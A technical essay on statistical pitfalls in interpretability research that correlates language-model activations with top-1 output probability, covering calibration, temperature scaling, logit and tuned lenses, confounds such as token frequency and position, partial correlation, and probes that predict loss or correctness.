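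Those differences may also be uninformative about an answer's quality. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that confidence scores gave the clearest signal when computed from the least likely 10% of tokens in a piece of reasoning, and that including more than 15% weakened the signal. Log-probability gives those tokens the most weight, but it can also give great weight to harmless choices of wording, since many of the low-probability tokens in that study were interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright".

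Regression for bounded outcomes keeps the results in units of probability. Beta regression assumes that top-1 probability at a given activation follows a beta distribution, a flexible family between 0 and 1, with an average μ that satisfies

log(μ/(1 − μ)) = c + b·a

In beta regression, the fitted average can never exceed 1. The beta distribution can't handle values of exactly 0 or 1, so *Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) adds a separate probability for them. *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models* (Ospina and Ferrari, 2011) lets that probability depend on other variables, such as an activation.

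These inflated models suit data that can truly equal 1, such as the share of days on which it rained. A language model's softmax probability equals 1 only because of rounding, so an inflated model would be wrong to give those values a separate cause. *Inflated Beta Distributions* also discusses an alternative that describes rounding more accurately, because it treats each observation as a coarsened version of a hidden value strictly between 0 and 1.

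Fractional regression is simpler than beta regression. It uses the same equation for the average but assumes nothing about the rest of the distribution, so it can handle probabilities of exactly 1. It is still slower than a correlation, so researchers with tens of thousands of units may prefer to screen them with Spearman's correlation and fit regressions only to the strongest candidates. This screening will miss relationships that change direction and undervalue sparse features.

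A binned plot needs the fewest assumptions. The researcher sorts positions by activation, divides them into groups of equal size, and plots the average or median top-1 probability in each. The plot shows curves, ceilings and changes of direction. Zhu and colleagues warn that reliability diagrams can mislead when some bins contain few samples, because the diagram doesn't show the counts. Equal-sized groups avoid this, but a feature that is zero at 95% of positions needs one large group for its zeros. Averages also hide the scatter within groups, so a smooth rising curve can come from an activation that poorly predicts top-1 probability at individual positions.

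### Correlation and effect size

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a pattern, not how much the probability changes. Suppose top-1 probability rises exactly linearly from 0.980 to 0.990 as one neuron's activation goes from 0 to 10, and from 0.2 to 0.9 as another's does the same. Both correlations are 1, although the second change in probability is 70 times as large. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* makes a related point about measuring instruments, which can correlate highly while giving very different readings.

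The slope is closer to an effect size. For a straight-line fit it is

slope = r · (standard deviation of y) / (standard deviation of a)

Suppose an activation has a correlation of 0.3 with the log-odds of the top-1 probability, and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3. When the activation is one standard deviation higher, the log-odds are 0.9 higher on average. That increase would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.71, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996. Because the change in probability depends on the starting probability, a study that reports the change should also report where it started. The slope describes an association, and changing the activation might have a different effect or none.

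A statistically significant correlation can still be very weak. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* supports its claim that the number of active neurons tracks entropy with scatter plots and p-values below 0.05. With 10,000 independent observations, a correlation of 0.02 would pass that threshold while explaining only 0.04% of the variance. Neighbouring tokens also aren't independent, so the usual p-values are less reliable.

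A correlation between an activation and top-1 probability is much easier to interpret if the study also reports:

- the distribution of top-1 probability in the sample, including the share of values stored as exactly 1
- the scale, the correlation measure and the treatment of ties
- the slope with its confidence interval, and the standard deviations of both variables
- the average top-1 probability in the lowest and highest tenths of activation, or for a sparse feature, when it is active and inactive
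- the correlation without the most extreme activations

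## How miscalibration changes conclusions about internals

Suppose a neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.8 with top-1 probability in an overconfident chat model, which is right on only 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.95. A researcher can conclude that the neuron's activation rises with the output probability, whatever the model's accuracy, but the correlation isn't enough to show that the neuron encodes how likely the answer is to be right.

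### Which claims need calibration

Stolfo and colleagues showed that a neuron in GPT-2 Small flattens the output by comparing the distribution with and without the neuron's usual activity. That result would hold even if every prediction were wrong. Other claims ask more of the top-1 probability:

| Claim about an activation | What the top-1 probability must provide |
|---|---|
| It raises or lowers the output probability | Nothing |
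| It rises and falls with the output probability | Nothing, though a new scale can change the correlation |
| It ranks right answers above wrong ones | Good discrimination |
| It encodes the chance of being right | Calibration at every level of the activation |
| It marks confident errors | A cut-off with a known meaning |
| It reflects more confidence in one model, language or layer than in another | Similar calibration in both |

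The requirement for the fourth claim follows from a short identity. Let a be the activation, p the top-1 probability, and y equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

cov(a, y) = cov(a, p) + cov(a, y − p)

A study that correlates activations with confidence measures the first term on the right. To draw conclusions about correctness, it has to assume that the second term, the covariance between the activation and the calibration error, is small. A probability that is 0.15 too high on every question doesn't affect the second term, which changes only when the overconfidence varies with the activation.

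A researcher who can grade the model's answers can test an activation against correctness directly, without assuming that confidence tracks correctness. Kumaran and colleagues tested linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's residual stream at the last prompt token against both confidence and correctness. The probes explained 58% of the variance in the model's rescaled confidence, but their AUROC for correctness was only 0.59. In the same comparison, the rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, so the probes may have done poorly because confidence itself predicted correctness only weakly. Elsewhere the paper reports an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma's confidence. If that figure is the relevant one, the probes missed much of the information about correctness that the confidence contained.

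### What recalibration preserves

Some recalibration methods replace each top-1 probability with a new value that depends only on the old one. If higher values always stay higher, the ranking doesn't change, and neither do Spearman's correlation and AUROC. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, never reverses the order of two confidences, but its flat steps turn some different confidences into ties.

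Temperature scaling can change the ranking, as an earlier example showed. If token j's logit is dⱼ below the top one, then

top-1 probability at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

The sum depends on how many rivals there are and how far below the top token they lie. Suppose question A has one rival, 2 logits below the top token, and question B has ten rivals, each 5 logits below:

| Temperature | Question A | Question B |
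|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.549 |

B has higher confidence than A at a temperature of one, but the order switches at about 1.30, and A has higher confidence at a temperature of two. Each of B's ten alternatives has negligible probability at first, but raising the temperature increases the probability of all ten at once.

With two options, the sum has a single term, so the order can't change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives this and gives a three-class example in which the order changes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example with three images. The image with a probability of 0.4 for its top class and 0.2 for each of the others ranks second by confidence. It ranks first at a temperature of 0.3 and last at 3.0.

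Published work sometimes omits the condition that there are only two options. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) states that temperature scaling won't change a ranking by softmax score. Kumaran and colleagues make a similar claim about four options. It holds approximately when the rescaling is mild, but their fitted temperatures were 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen, 5.1 for Gemma and 29.3 for DeepSeek. Suppose GPT-4o's other three options are 2, 20 and 20 logits below the top option on one question, and 5, 5 and 5 below on another. The raw confidences are 0.88 and 0.98, but at a temperature of 4.1 they become 0.61 and 0.53, which reverses the ranking. Kumaran and colleagues calculated their AUROCs at the fitted temperatures, so the results are valid for the rescaled confidences but may not apply to the raw ones.

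Equal sums mark the temperature at which a pair of inputs switches order. A and B have equal sums only at 1.30, but their order is reversed at every higher temperature. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that reordering affects only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs, but it counts only those for which the two sums are equal at the chosen temperature, which leaves out pairs that have already switched. How often reordering happens has to be checked on the data. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) sets a good example by reporting its ranking results for both raw and rescaled probabilities.

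Temperature also changes what the top-1 probability measures. Near zero, the ranking of predictions by top-1 probability depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits, while at very high temperatures it depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others, including those of thousands of irrelevant tokens. Ranking predictions by the gap between the top two logits avoids this problem, since dividing every gap by the same temperature keeps their order, but it ignores all the other tokens.

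A comparison between a probe and top-1 probability can depend on the scale of the logits. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) raises this concern about a probe that uses a network's internal prediction errors. Networks trained with cross-entropy had larger logits, and their softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for the other networks. The probe could look worse against this stronger baseline even if it were just as informative. Reporting the baseline at both its fitted temperature and a temperature of 1 would show how much logit scale affects the comparison.

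A probe can also outperform top-1 probability just by correcting the probability's miscalibration. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small with a probe for the loss on each token. After linear controls for top-1 probability and activation length, the probe's rank correlation with loss was 0.289. Carmichael then trained a small neural network to predict loss from those two numbers and controlled for its prediction instead. The correlation was 0.319, so a simple remapping of top-1 probability doesn't explain the probe's success. The network couldn't reproduce temperature scaling, though, because it had no information about the other logits. Adding output entropy to the linear controls lowered the correlation to 0.211, which suggests that the probe was partly detecting the shape of the output distribution.

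### Errors above a cut-off

To study confident mistakes, researchers might collect all errors with a top-1 probability above 0.9 and look for activations that distinguish them. In the earlier example of 200 answers, 75 had a top-1 probability above 0.9, with a mean of 0.98, and 18 of those were wrong. A calibrated model would have gotten only one or two of the 75 wrong. Most of the 18 are therefore ordinary errors by an overconfident model, and a feature they share may have nothing to do with unusual certainty.

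Recalibration also changes which errors count as confident. With two options and a temperature of two, an answer needs a raw probability above about 0.988 to stay above 0.9. With more than two options, recalibration can replace some cases with others, not just remove them. At a temperature of one, a cut-off of 0.9 selects question B and excludes question A, while at a temperature of two, a cut-off of 0.7 does the reverse. Two studies of "confident errors" in the same model could therefore select different examples.

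How cautious a model appears depends on whether its confidence is rescaled. In Kumaran and colleagues' work, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a rescaled confidence of about 77%. If only one rival option was plausible, this corresponds to a raw probability of 0.993, which makes the model seem far more cautious. The rescaled figure is better for comparing models because each model has its own temperature.

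Rescaled confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than raw confidence did (R² of 0.153 versus 0.063). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that calibration gives a better measure of the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation is that rescaling spreads out probabilities crowded near 1, which makes them easier to use in a regression. Running the same regression on raw log-odds would help distinguish the two explanations.

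Selecting a fixed share of cases, such as the most confident 10%, gives the same set after any remapping of confidence scores that keeps their order. Carmichael compares error-detection methods this way, letting each flag the same percentage of tokens. However, temperature scaling can reorder cases and so change which ones are selected, and the most confident 10% of answers may still be much more accurate in one model than in another.

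### Uneven miscalibration

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and arithmetic questions and gets 65% right in each subject. Its mean top-1 probability is 0.85 on history and 0.65 on arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. A feature that equals 1 for history and 0 for arithmetic then has these correlations:

- with top-1 probability, 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.71
- with correctness, 0

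In the identity above, cov(a, p) is 0.05 and cov(a, y − p) is −0.05, so cov(a, y) is 0. The feature detects the subject and contains no information about whether the answer is right, but a search for "confidence features" would probably rank it near the top.

Remapping all the confidences with one increasing function can't fix this, because history questions would still tend to have higher confidence than arithmetic ones. Recalibrating each subject separately would bring both mean confidences to 0.65 and remove the correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for each subject would also expose the problem, because this feature doesn't vary within a subject.

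A feature can also correlate with correctness but not with confidence, even in a model that looks perfectly calibrated. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of history and arithmetic questions, and a model gives every answer a probability of 0.8 but is right on 70% of the history questions and 90% of the arithmetic questions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A feature that detects arithmetic has no correlation with confidence, but a correlation of 0.25 with correctness. A zero ECE on the whole test set therefore doesn't imply that the second term in the identity is zero.

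### Comparing languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found this kind of uneven miscalibration between languages. They tested eight families of open models on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. They also used Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. These are some of their MMMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

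| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | 37.1% | 31.2% |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 26.8% | 21.8% |
| Korean | 42.5% | 31.2% | 33.5% | 29.5% |

Accuracy was almost the same in Japanese and Korean, but mean confidence was 7 points higher in Korean. On average, the model was more confident in its wrong Korean answers than in its right Japanese ones. Across these questions, a feature that only distinguished the two scripts would correlate with confidence but hardly at all with correctness. A fixed confidence cut-off would be just as misleading, since 74% of right English answers had a confidence of at least 0.5, compared with 8% of right Japanese answers.

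Some of this underconfidence may come from the model putting probability on other ways of starting its reply, rather than from doubt about the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe confidence as the largest of four option probabilities that add up to one, which would make it at least 25%. But the Japanese average is 24.0%, so the softmax must have included other tokens. These tokens may have taken more probability in some languages than in others. However, Zhou and colleagues report that English keeps its advantage when they score whole option texts or the letter the model generates.

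The paper's main comparison is between an average ECE of 23.1% outside English and 4.6% in English for the same Llama model. The size of that difference is doubtful. The square of a properly weighted ECE can't exceed the Brier score, because the square of an average gap is never larger than the average squared gap. But for Mistral in Bengali, the paper reports an ECE of 0.497, whose square (0.247) is larger than the reported Brier score of 0.117. Giving all ten bins equal weight would explain this. Nearly every answer was wrong, so each bin's error would be close to its midpoint, and the midpoints of ten equal bins average 0.5. Equal weighting exaggerates the error when some bins hold only a few answers.

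English also does better on measures that don't use bins, but the difference is smaller. Llama's mean confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy in English and, on average, 6.7 points below in the other languages. Its AUROC was 0.80 in English and 0.64 in the other languages.

Using a single temperature for all languages improved calibration only where the errors went in the same direction. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident across languages, and temperature scaling cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.244 to 0.154. Llama's ECE rose slightly, from 0.224 to 0.234.

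### Comparing base and chat models

Post-training can change the scale of the logits without changing how an activation relates to the evidence. Suppose that in a base model with two possible answers, an activation equals the log-odds of the top token and has a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with top-1 probability. If post-training doubles every logit gap without changing the activation, this correlation falls to 0.73 because more of the probabilities are close to 1. The activation's correlation with log-odds is 1 in both models, and only the slope of log-odds against the activation has doubled. A researcher who measured confidence by top-1 probability might still conclude that post-training had weakened the model's representation of confidence.

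The same change affects any comparison at a fixed level of confidence. If the gaps double, the chat model gives 0.9 to answers that the base model gave 0.75, so a sample of tokens above 0.9 includes harder cases for the chat model than for the base model. Comparing activations on the same questions avoids this, as does matching by accuracy after fitting a separate temperature for each model on graded answers.

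### Reading probabilities from intermediate layers

Researchers can also calculate a probability at an earlier layer by multiplying the residual stream there by the unembedding matrix, as if the network ended at that layer. This method is known as the logit lens. Zhou and colleagues used a version of it to measure, at each layer, the probability of the answer that the final layer would choose, and compared that probability with whether the final answer was right. Because a layer may favor a different answer, the probability they measured is not always the layer's own top-1 probability.

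In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer. In most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 of 32 in Aya. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training centred on English specialises the last layers for English output at the expense of confidence in other languages. They then chose layers on one set of questions and tested them on another:

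| Model and source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, final layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.64 |
| Llama, best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.71 |
| Llama, average of better-calibrated layers | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.74 |
| Aya, final layer | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Aya, best single layer | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.67 |
| Aya, average of better-calibrated layers | 0.131 | 0.238 | 0.69 |

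Llama's intermediate layers ranked right and wrong answers better than its final layer did, which supports the idea that some information about correctness is lost near the output. Aya's best layer ranked them slightly worse than its final layer did. Temperature scaling of Aya's final layer gave a lower ECE (0.154) and Brier score (0.238) than switching to the best single layer, so the earlier layer probably helped Aya mainly by making its confidence less extreme.

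An overconfident model can have low ECE at an intermediate layer even if that layer doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama solved 18% of the Bengali problems in a set of translated mathematics problems. Using the margin between the top two tokens as confidence, its ECE was 0.66 at the final layer and only 0.016 at layer 23. If confidence rises gradually from near zero in the early layers to a high value at the end, it must pass the model's accuracy of 0.18 somewhere in between, and ECE can be low there.

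The logit lens also adds its own error. The unembedding matrix is trained to read the final layer's vectors, but earlier layers can store the same information in directions that later layers have yet to convert. Suppose the final gap between two answers is 5 logits, which gives a probability of 0.993. If an earlier layer has already determined the answer, but only 40% of the gap lies in directions the matrix reads, the lens shows a gap of 2 logits and a probability of 0.881. Confidence then appears to grow over the remaining layers, although the network has only changed how it stores the answer. Zhou and colleagues' formula does not include the final normalisation. Skipping that step would add another distortion, because the logits would then depend on the length of the residual vector at each layer.

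The tuned lens reduces the mismatch by training a separate linear map with an offset for each layer, so that the resulting distribution is as close as possible to the model's final one. It therefore also copies the final layer's miscalibration. If the final layer gives 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time, a perfect tuned lens will do the same. To compare how well different layers predict correctness, a researcher can fit a temperature for each layer on graded answers, then compare Brier scores and AUROCs on new questions.

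## Confounds and computation shared by activations and output

An activation can correlate with top-1 probability because the network computes the output from it, or because some feature of the text affects both. Either can produce a strong correlation even if the model has no separate internal estimate of its confidence.

### The built-in link at the last layer

Top-1 probability is a deterministic function of the final residual vector. A probe trained on that vector and flexible enough to copy the normalisation, unembedding and softmax would predict it perfectly in any transformer, so its success wouldn't be a finding about the particular model.

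A linear probe can still fail on the same vector. Suppose A and B are the only plausible tokens. The log-odds of A equal A's logit minus B's, which is a linear function of the normalised vector. Either token may be on top, so the top token's log-odds equal the absolute value of that gap. If the gap is −4, −1, 1 or 4 equally often, the top token's log-odds are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and their correlation with the gap is zero. The vector determines the top-1 probability, but a linear probe can predict it only if some other direction in the vector varies with it.

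Single components have a weaker version of this link because the final vector is the sum of all their outputs. If the top token's log-odds are the sum of 100 independent contributions with equal variance, each contribution has a correlation of 1/√100 = 0.10 with the total. Over 10,000 independent positions, the standard error is about 0.01, so all 100 components would qualify as "confidence units" under a significance test.

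### How the link weakens in earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the residual vector at one position no longer determines the output, because later layers add to it and bring in information from other positions. Suppose the final log-odds are the sum of a part already present at some layer and an independent part added later, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The correlation between the early part and the total is

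s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂²)

This correlation is 0.45 if the standard deviations are 1 and 2, and 0.89 if they are 2 and 1. A probe's correlation with top-1 probability can therefore rise steadily with depth even if no layer processes confidence in a special way.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) decoded text from the intermediate layers of Llama chat models. In their examples from the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct, layers 5 and 15 gave seemingly random tokens, while layers 25 and 31 gave tokens related to the final output. A probe that predicts confidence from layer 15 is therefore harder to dismiss as merely reading the output than one at layer 31.

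Another possible explanation for early success is that the residual stream contains a lot of information about the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a given object was present. Probes on the best layer recovered nearly every attribute of the scene with close to perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. They also recovered how much noise or blur the researchers had added, which affects the model's answer. A probe trained to predict the models' confidence could therefore succeed just by detecting blur. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that probing measures whether information is available, which doesn't show that the model uses it.

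### Common causes in ordinary text

Token frequency is a confound. The residual stream at each position starts from a vector for the current token, so many activations depend on that token, which also limits what can come next. Thousands of words can follow "the", while "Burkina" is almost always followed by "Faso". A unit that responds to common function words will therefore tend to correlate negatively with top-1 probability. The frequency of the predicted token matters too, since token frequency neurons make common tokens more or less likely.

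Tokenisers also split rarer words into pieces, and the last pieces are often easy to predict. Suppose 20% of positions fall inside a half-written word, where top-1 probability averages 0.9, and the average elsewhere is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. A unit that is 1 inside words and 0 elsewhere has a correlation with top-1 probability of

√(0.0256 / (0.0256 + 0.09)) = 0.47

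The variance between the two groups is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.0256. A correlation of 0.47 would put this unit high on most lists of confidence neurons, even though it only detects word fragments.

Position in the text is a confound because it affects both the model's confidence and its activations. Near the start of a passage, the model has little context, so its predictions are usually less certain. Activations also vary with position, and GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. Dropping the first few tokens of every passage removes the most extreme cases.

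Repeated passages, such as licence notices and page templates, make the next token easy to copy and also activate the attention heads that copy it. As a result, the activation of neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small can rise with confidence on repeated text even though the neuron itself lowers confidence.

The length of the residual vector, or activation norm, varies with several of these features. In many transformers, the vector at the first position is far longer than the rest. A unit's raw activation may then be large because the whole vector is long.

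### Removing a confound with partial correlation

Partial correlation is the usual way to adjust for a measured confound. Let a be the activation, p the top-1 probability and f the token's frequency. The partial correlation is

r(a, p | f) = [r(a, p) − r(a, f) · r(p, f)] / √[(1 − r(a, f)²) · (1 − r(p, f)²)]

Suppose frequency has a correlation of 0.6 with both the activation and the probability, which have a correlation of 0.36 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation controlling for frequency is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so frequency accounts for the whole correlation. If the raw correlation were 0.50, the partial correlation would be 0.14/0.64 ≈ 0.22.

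A researcher can also compute the partial correlation by using separate linear regressions to predict the activation and the probability from frequency, then correlating the residuals. If there are several confounds, both regressions include all of them. Replacing every variable with its ranks before the regressions gives a partial Spearman correlation.

The adjustment is only as good as the measurement of the confound. Researchers often don't know how common a token was in a model's training data and count it in some other text. Suppose that count has a correlation of 0.8 with the true frequency. Its correlation with the activation and with the probability drops from 0.6 to 0.48, and the partial correlation becomes

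(0.36 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) = 0.17

The true value is zero. With 10,000 independent tokens, 0.17 would look overwhelmingly significant.

A straight-line adjustment also misses curved effects. Confidence may rise over the first fifty tokens and then level off, and a line fitted to position will leave part of that pattern in the data. Comparing tokens only with others in the same range of positions avoids assuming a shape for the effect, as does comparing word fragments only with other word fragments.

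For confidence in whole answers, the confounds are properties of the question, such as its difficulty. When Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence predicts abstention, they controlled for each question's difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the answer options reshuffled. In a further statistical model, they added a score for how well retrieved documents matched the question and ten components of the question's embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. The effect of confidence was still about ten times as large as the effects of the alternatives.

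*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) extends the idea of partial correlation from single numbers to the vectors that probes use. It measures how much a representation helps predict a property when the predictor already has a baseline, rather than whether the representation predicts the property better than the baseline does. In the paper's case study, the baseline was the identity of the word. Conditioning on it showed that properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. For confidence research, the baseline can be the output distribution.

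### Carmichael's controls for output confidence

Carmichael applied controls of this kind to activation probes in a preprint with a single author. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and record each token's loss, the top-1 probability and the length of the residual vector at one layer.
2. Fit a regression that predicts loss from top-1 probability and length.
3. Label each token by whether its loss was higher than the regression predicted.
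4. Train a linear probe to predict that label from the residual vector, using about 270,000 tokens for GPT-2 Small.
5. On other text, calculate the Spearman correlation between the probe's score and the loss, with and without the controls.

The preprint gives the effect of each set of controls for three models:

| Controls | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
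| Length | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Top-1 probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top-1 probability and length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, plus output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In GPT-2 Small, controlling for top-1 probability reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, and also controlling for length made no further difference. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for both reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3% (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

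Carmichael concludes that much of what probes find is "output confidence in disguise". However, the preprint describes only probes trained on the adjusted label from the third step. Most other researchers train probes directly on loss or correctness, and the percentage overlap with top-1 probability could be higher or lower for those probes.

The null tests were reassuring. When Carmichael shuffled the labels before training on GPT-2 Small, the controlled correlation averaged 0.014 over ten attempts, versus 0.292 with the real labels. Random directions in the 14 trained models, a different check from probing an untrained network, scored between −0.055 and 0.023. Simple statistics, such as the share of active units, all scored slightly below zero. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the result by at most 0.017 in the four models tested, so the probe's result didn't depend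 on an overfitted label.

On web pages from C4, a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but a probe trained on C4 itself scored −0.029. Carmichael treats the failure as evidence that the label isn't trivial to predict. The Wikipedia probe detected a linear signal in the same model on the same kind of text, so the failure also shows that the training procedure can miss a signal that exists. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such signal.

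This matters for the preprint's main claim, which is that a model's architecture and training determine whether the signal survives. To test whether the signal is more than a copy of the output, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from the last layer and controlled for its predictions as well:

| Model | Top-1 and length controlled | Last-layer prediction also controlled |
|---|---|---|
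| GPT-2 Small | 0.288 | 0.140 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

About half the signal remained in most of the models where it was strong. Pythia 410M and 1.4B, which both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, scored near 0.10, while the other Pythia sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. More flexible probes didn't remove the difference. But GPT-2 Medium has the same configuration and scored 0.290, so the configuration alone can't be the cause. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe matters too. Scores also changed during training. Pythia 1.4B's score fell to 0.113, rose to 0.214 and ended at 0.106, which makes a comparison of final checkpoints less convincing.

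In a separate analysis, Carmichael controlled for top-1 probability, entropy, the token's frequency and how unusual its activation vector was. Together the four controls accounted for about 67% of the raw signal in GPT-2 Small. The share credited to top-1 probability ranged from −2% to 26%, depending on the order in which Carmichael added the controls. In the other analysis, controlling for top-1 probability alone cut the correlation by 44%, so the two analyses must measure the signal in different ways.

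The four controls did not include position, word fragments or repetition. These could matter, because the GPT-2 probe scored 0.539 on Python code, nearly twice its score on Wikipedia. Carmichael suggests that the probe detects structural difficulty, such as whether a bracket is about to close. If so, part of its signal reflects what kind of token comes next, and the probe may carry little information about the model's mistakes.

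### Loss is partly top-1 probability by definition

The loss on a token is −log of the probability the model gave it. If the top token is correct, the loss is −log p, where p is the top-1 probability. If it is wrong, the loss is at least that high, because no other token has a higher probability. At p = 0.9, a correct prediction has a loss of 0.11 and a wrong one has a loss of at least 2.30.

The choice of target therefore guaranteed some of the fall from 0.514 to 0.289. Any activation that tracks top-1 probability will also track loss, but will stop doing so once top-1 probability is held fixed. The controlled figure is more interesting because, among tokens with the same top-1 probability, a high loss means that the top token was wrong and that the model gave the right token very little probability.

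Even after controlling for top-1 probability, a probe's ability to predict loss can come entirely from information in the output distribution. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 0.5 in two contexts. In the first, one other token has the remaining 0.5, so the loss is always 0.69 nats. In the second, fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, and the average loss is 2.65 nats. The top token is right half the time in both contexts, so a probe that counts plausible alternatives can predict loss well at a fixed top-1 probability without any information about which predictions are wrong.

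The results with entropy controlled are therefore better evidence of information beyond the output. Qwen 2.5 7B's correlation of 0.103 is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the detection limit in the main analysis. The remaining logits can also carry information that both top-1 probability and entropy leave out. When Fedzechkina and colleagues asked a model whether an image contained a blue sphere, they could predict the sphere's size and material from the largest final logits, though the question mentioned neither.

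The regression that creates the labels is also flawed because it fits a straight line to a curve. Suppose it predicts a loss of 4.8 − 5p, with a slope close to those Carmichael reports. At p = 0.99 it predicts −0.15, but loss can't be negative. A correct prediction there has a loss of 0.01, so it is labeled "worse than expected", while a correct prediction at p = 0.9 is labeled "better than expected". The labels therefore still partly encode top-1 probability. Carmichael's nonlinear control didn't lower GPT-2 Small's correlation, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the main result.

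### Adjusting for a variable downstream of the activation

Token frequency influences the activation, which in turn influences top-1 probability, because the network computes its output from its activations. Controlling for frequency removes a correlation that the activation didn't cause, but controlling for top-1 probability also removes the activation's effect on the output.

The formula gives the same answer in both cases. Suppose a neuron raises top-1 probability, with a correlation of 0.6, and top-1 probability has a correlation of 0.5 with being right. If the neuron is related to correctness only through the output, its own correlation with correctness is 0.30, and the partial correlation is zero. A neuron that helps to set the model's confidence would then look redundant, just like one that merely responds to common words. The right controls depend on the question:

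| Question | Control for | Do not control for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activation change top-1 probability? | Frequency, position, word fragments, repetition | Entropy, the length of the final vector, or anything else computed from the activation |
| Does the activation help to predict errors? | Question difficulty, if that explanation would be uninteresting | Top-1 probability |
| Does it help to predict errors beyond what the output shows? | Top-1 probability, entropy and other output measures | |

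Entropy neurons illustrate the first row. They act mainly by changing the length of the final vector. A researcher who controlled for that length would therefore remove most of their effect and might conclude that they have none.

Top-1 probability is the right control for Carmichael's question, the last one in the table. With that control, the 60.3% is the share of the probe's correlation that a monitor could have got from the output. It doesn't measure how much of the correlation is spurious, because it includes any real influence of the activations on the model's confidence.

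Controlling for a downstream variable can also create a correlation. Suppose two independent internal quantities, a and b, have equal variance and add up to the log-odds of the top token. Only b has anything to do with being right, and a measure of answer quality equals b plus independent noise of the same variance. The correlation between a and quality is zero. But a has a correlation of 0.71 with the log-odds, and quality has one of 0.50, so the partial correlation is

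(0 − 0.71 × 0.50) / √(0.50 × 0.75) = −0.58

Among answers with the same log-odds, a higher *a* implies a lower *b*, and so a worse answer. The −0.58 is therefore not evidence that *a* makes answers worse. A monitor could still use *a* to detect when confidence has risen for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A probe trained to predict errors at a fixed top-1 probability will use quantities like *a* whenever it can decode them.

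### Do correctness probes beat the output?

Many studies train probes to predict whether a model's answer is right, and how good their results look depends heavily on the baseline. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness from the internals of six chat models with about 75% accuracy. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's hidden states gave 75.9%, against 69.9% for always guessing the more common outcome and 78.9% for asking the model for a confidence score after it had answered. The study's best features often came from decoding every layer into token probabilities. The informative comparison would be with a classifier given only the last layer's probabilities, since these are the model's ordinary output.

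In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe's measured advantage depended heavily on the baseline. The probe predicted which families of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, which is a different target from correctness. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of a classifier that used the model's written reasoning and 0.11 higher than that of one based on word counts, but only 0.033 higher than that of a baseline fitted to output entropy (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). With 135 families, the study couldn't distinguish the probe's performance from that of the entropy baseline.

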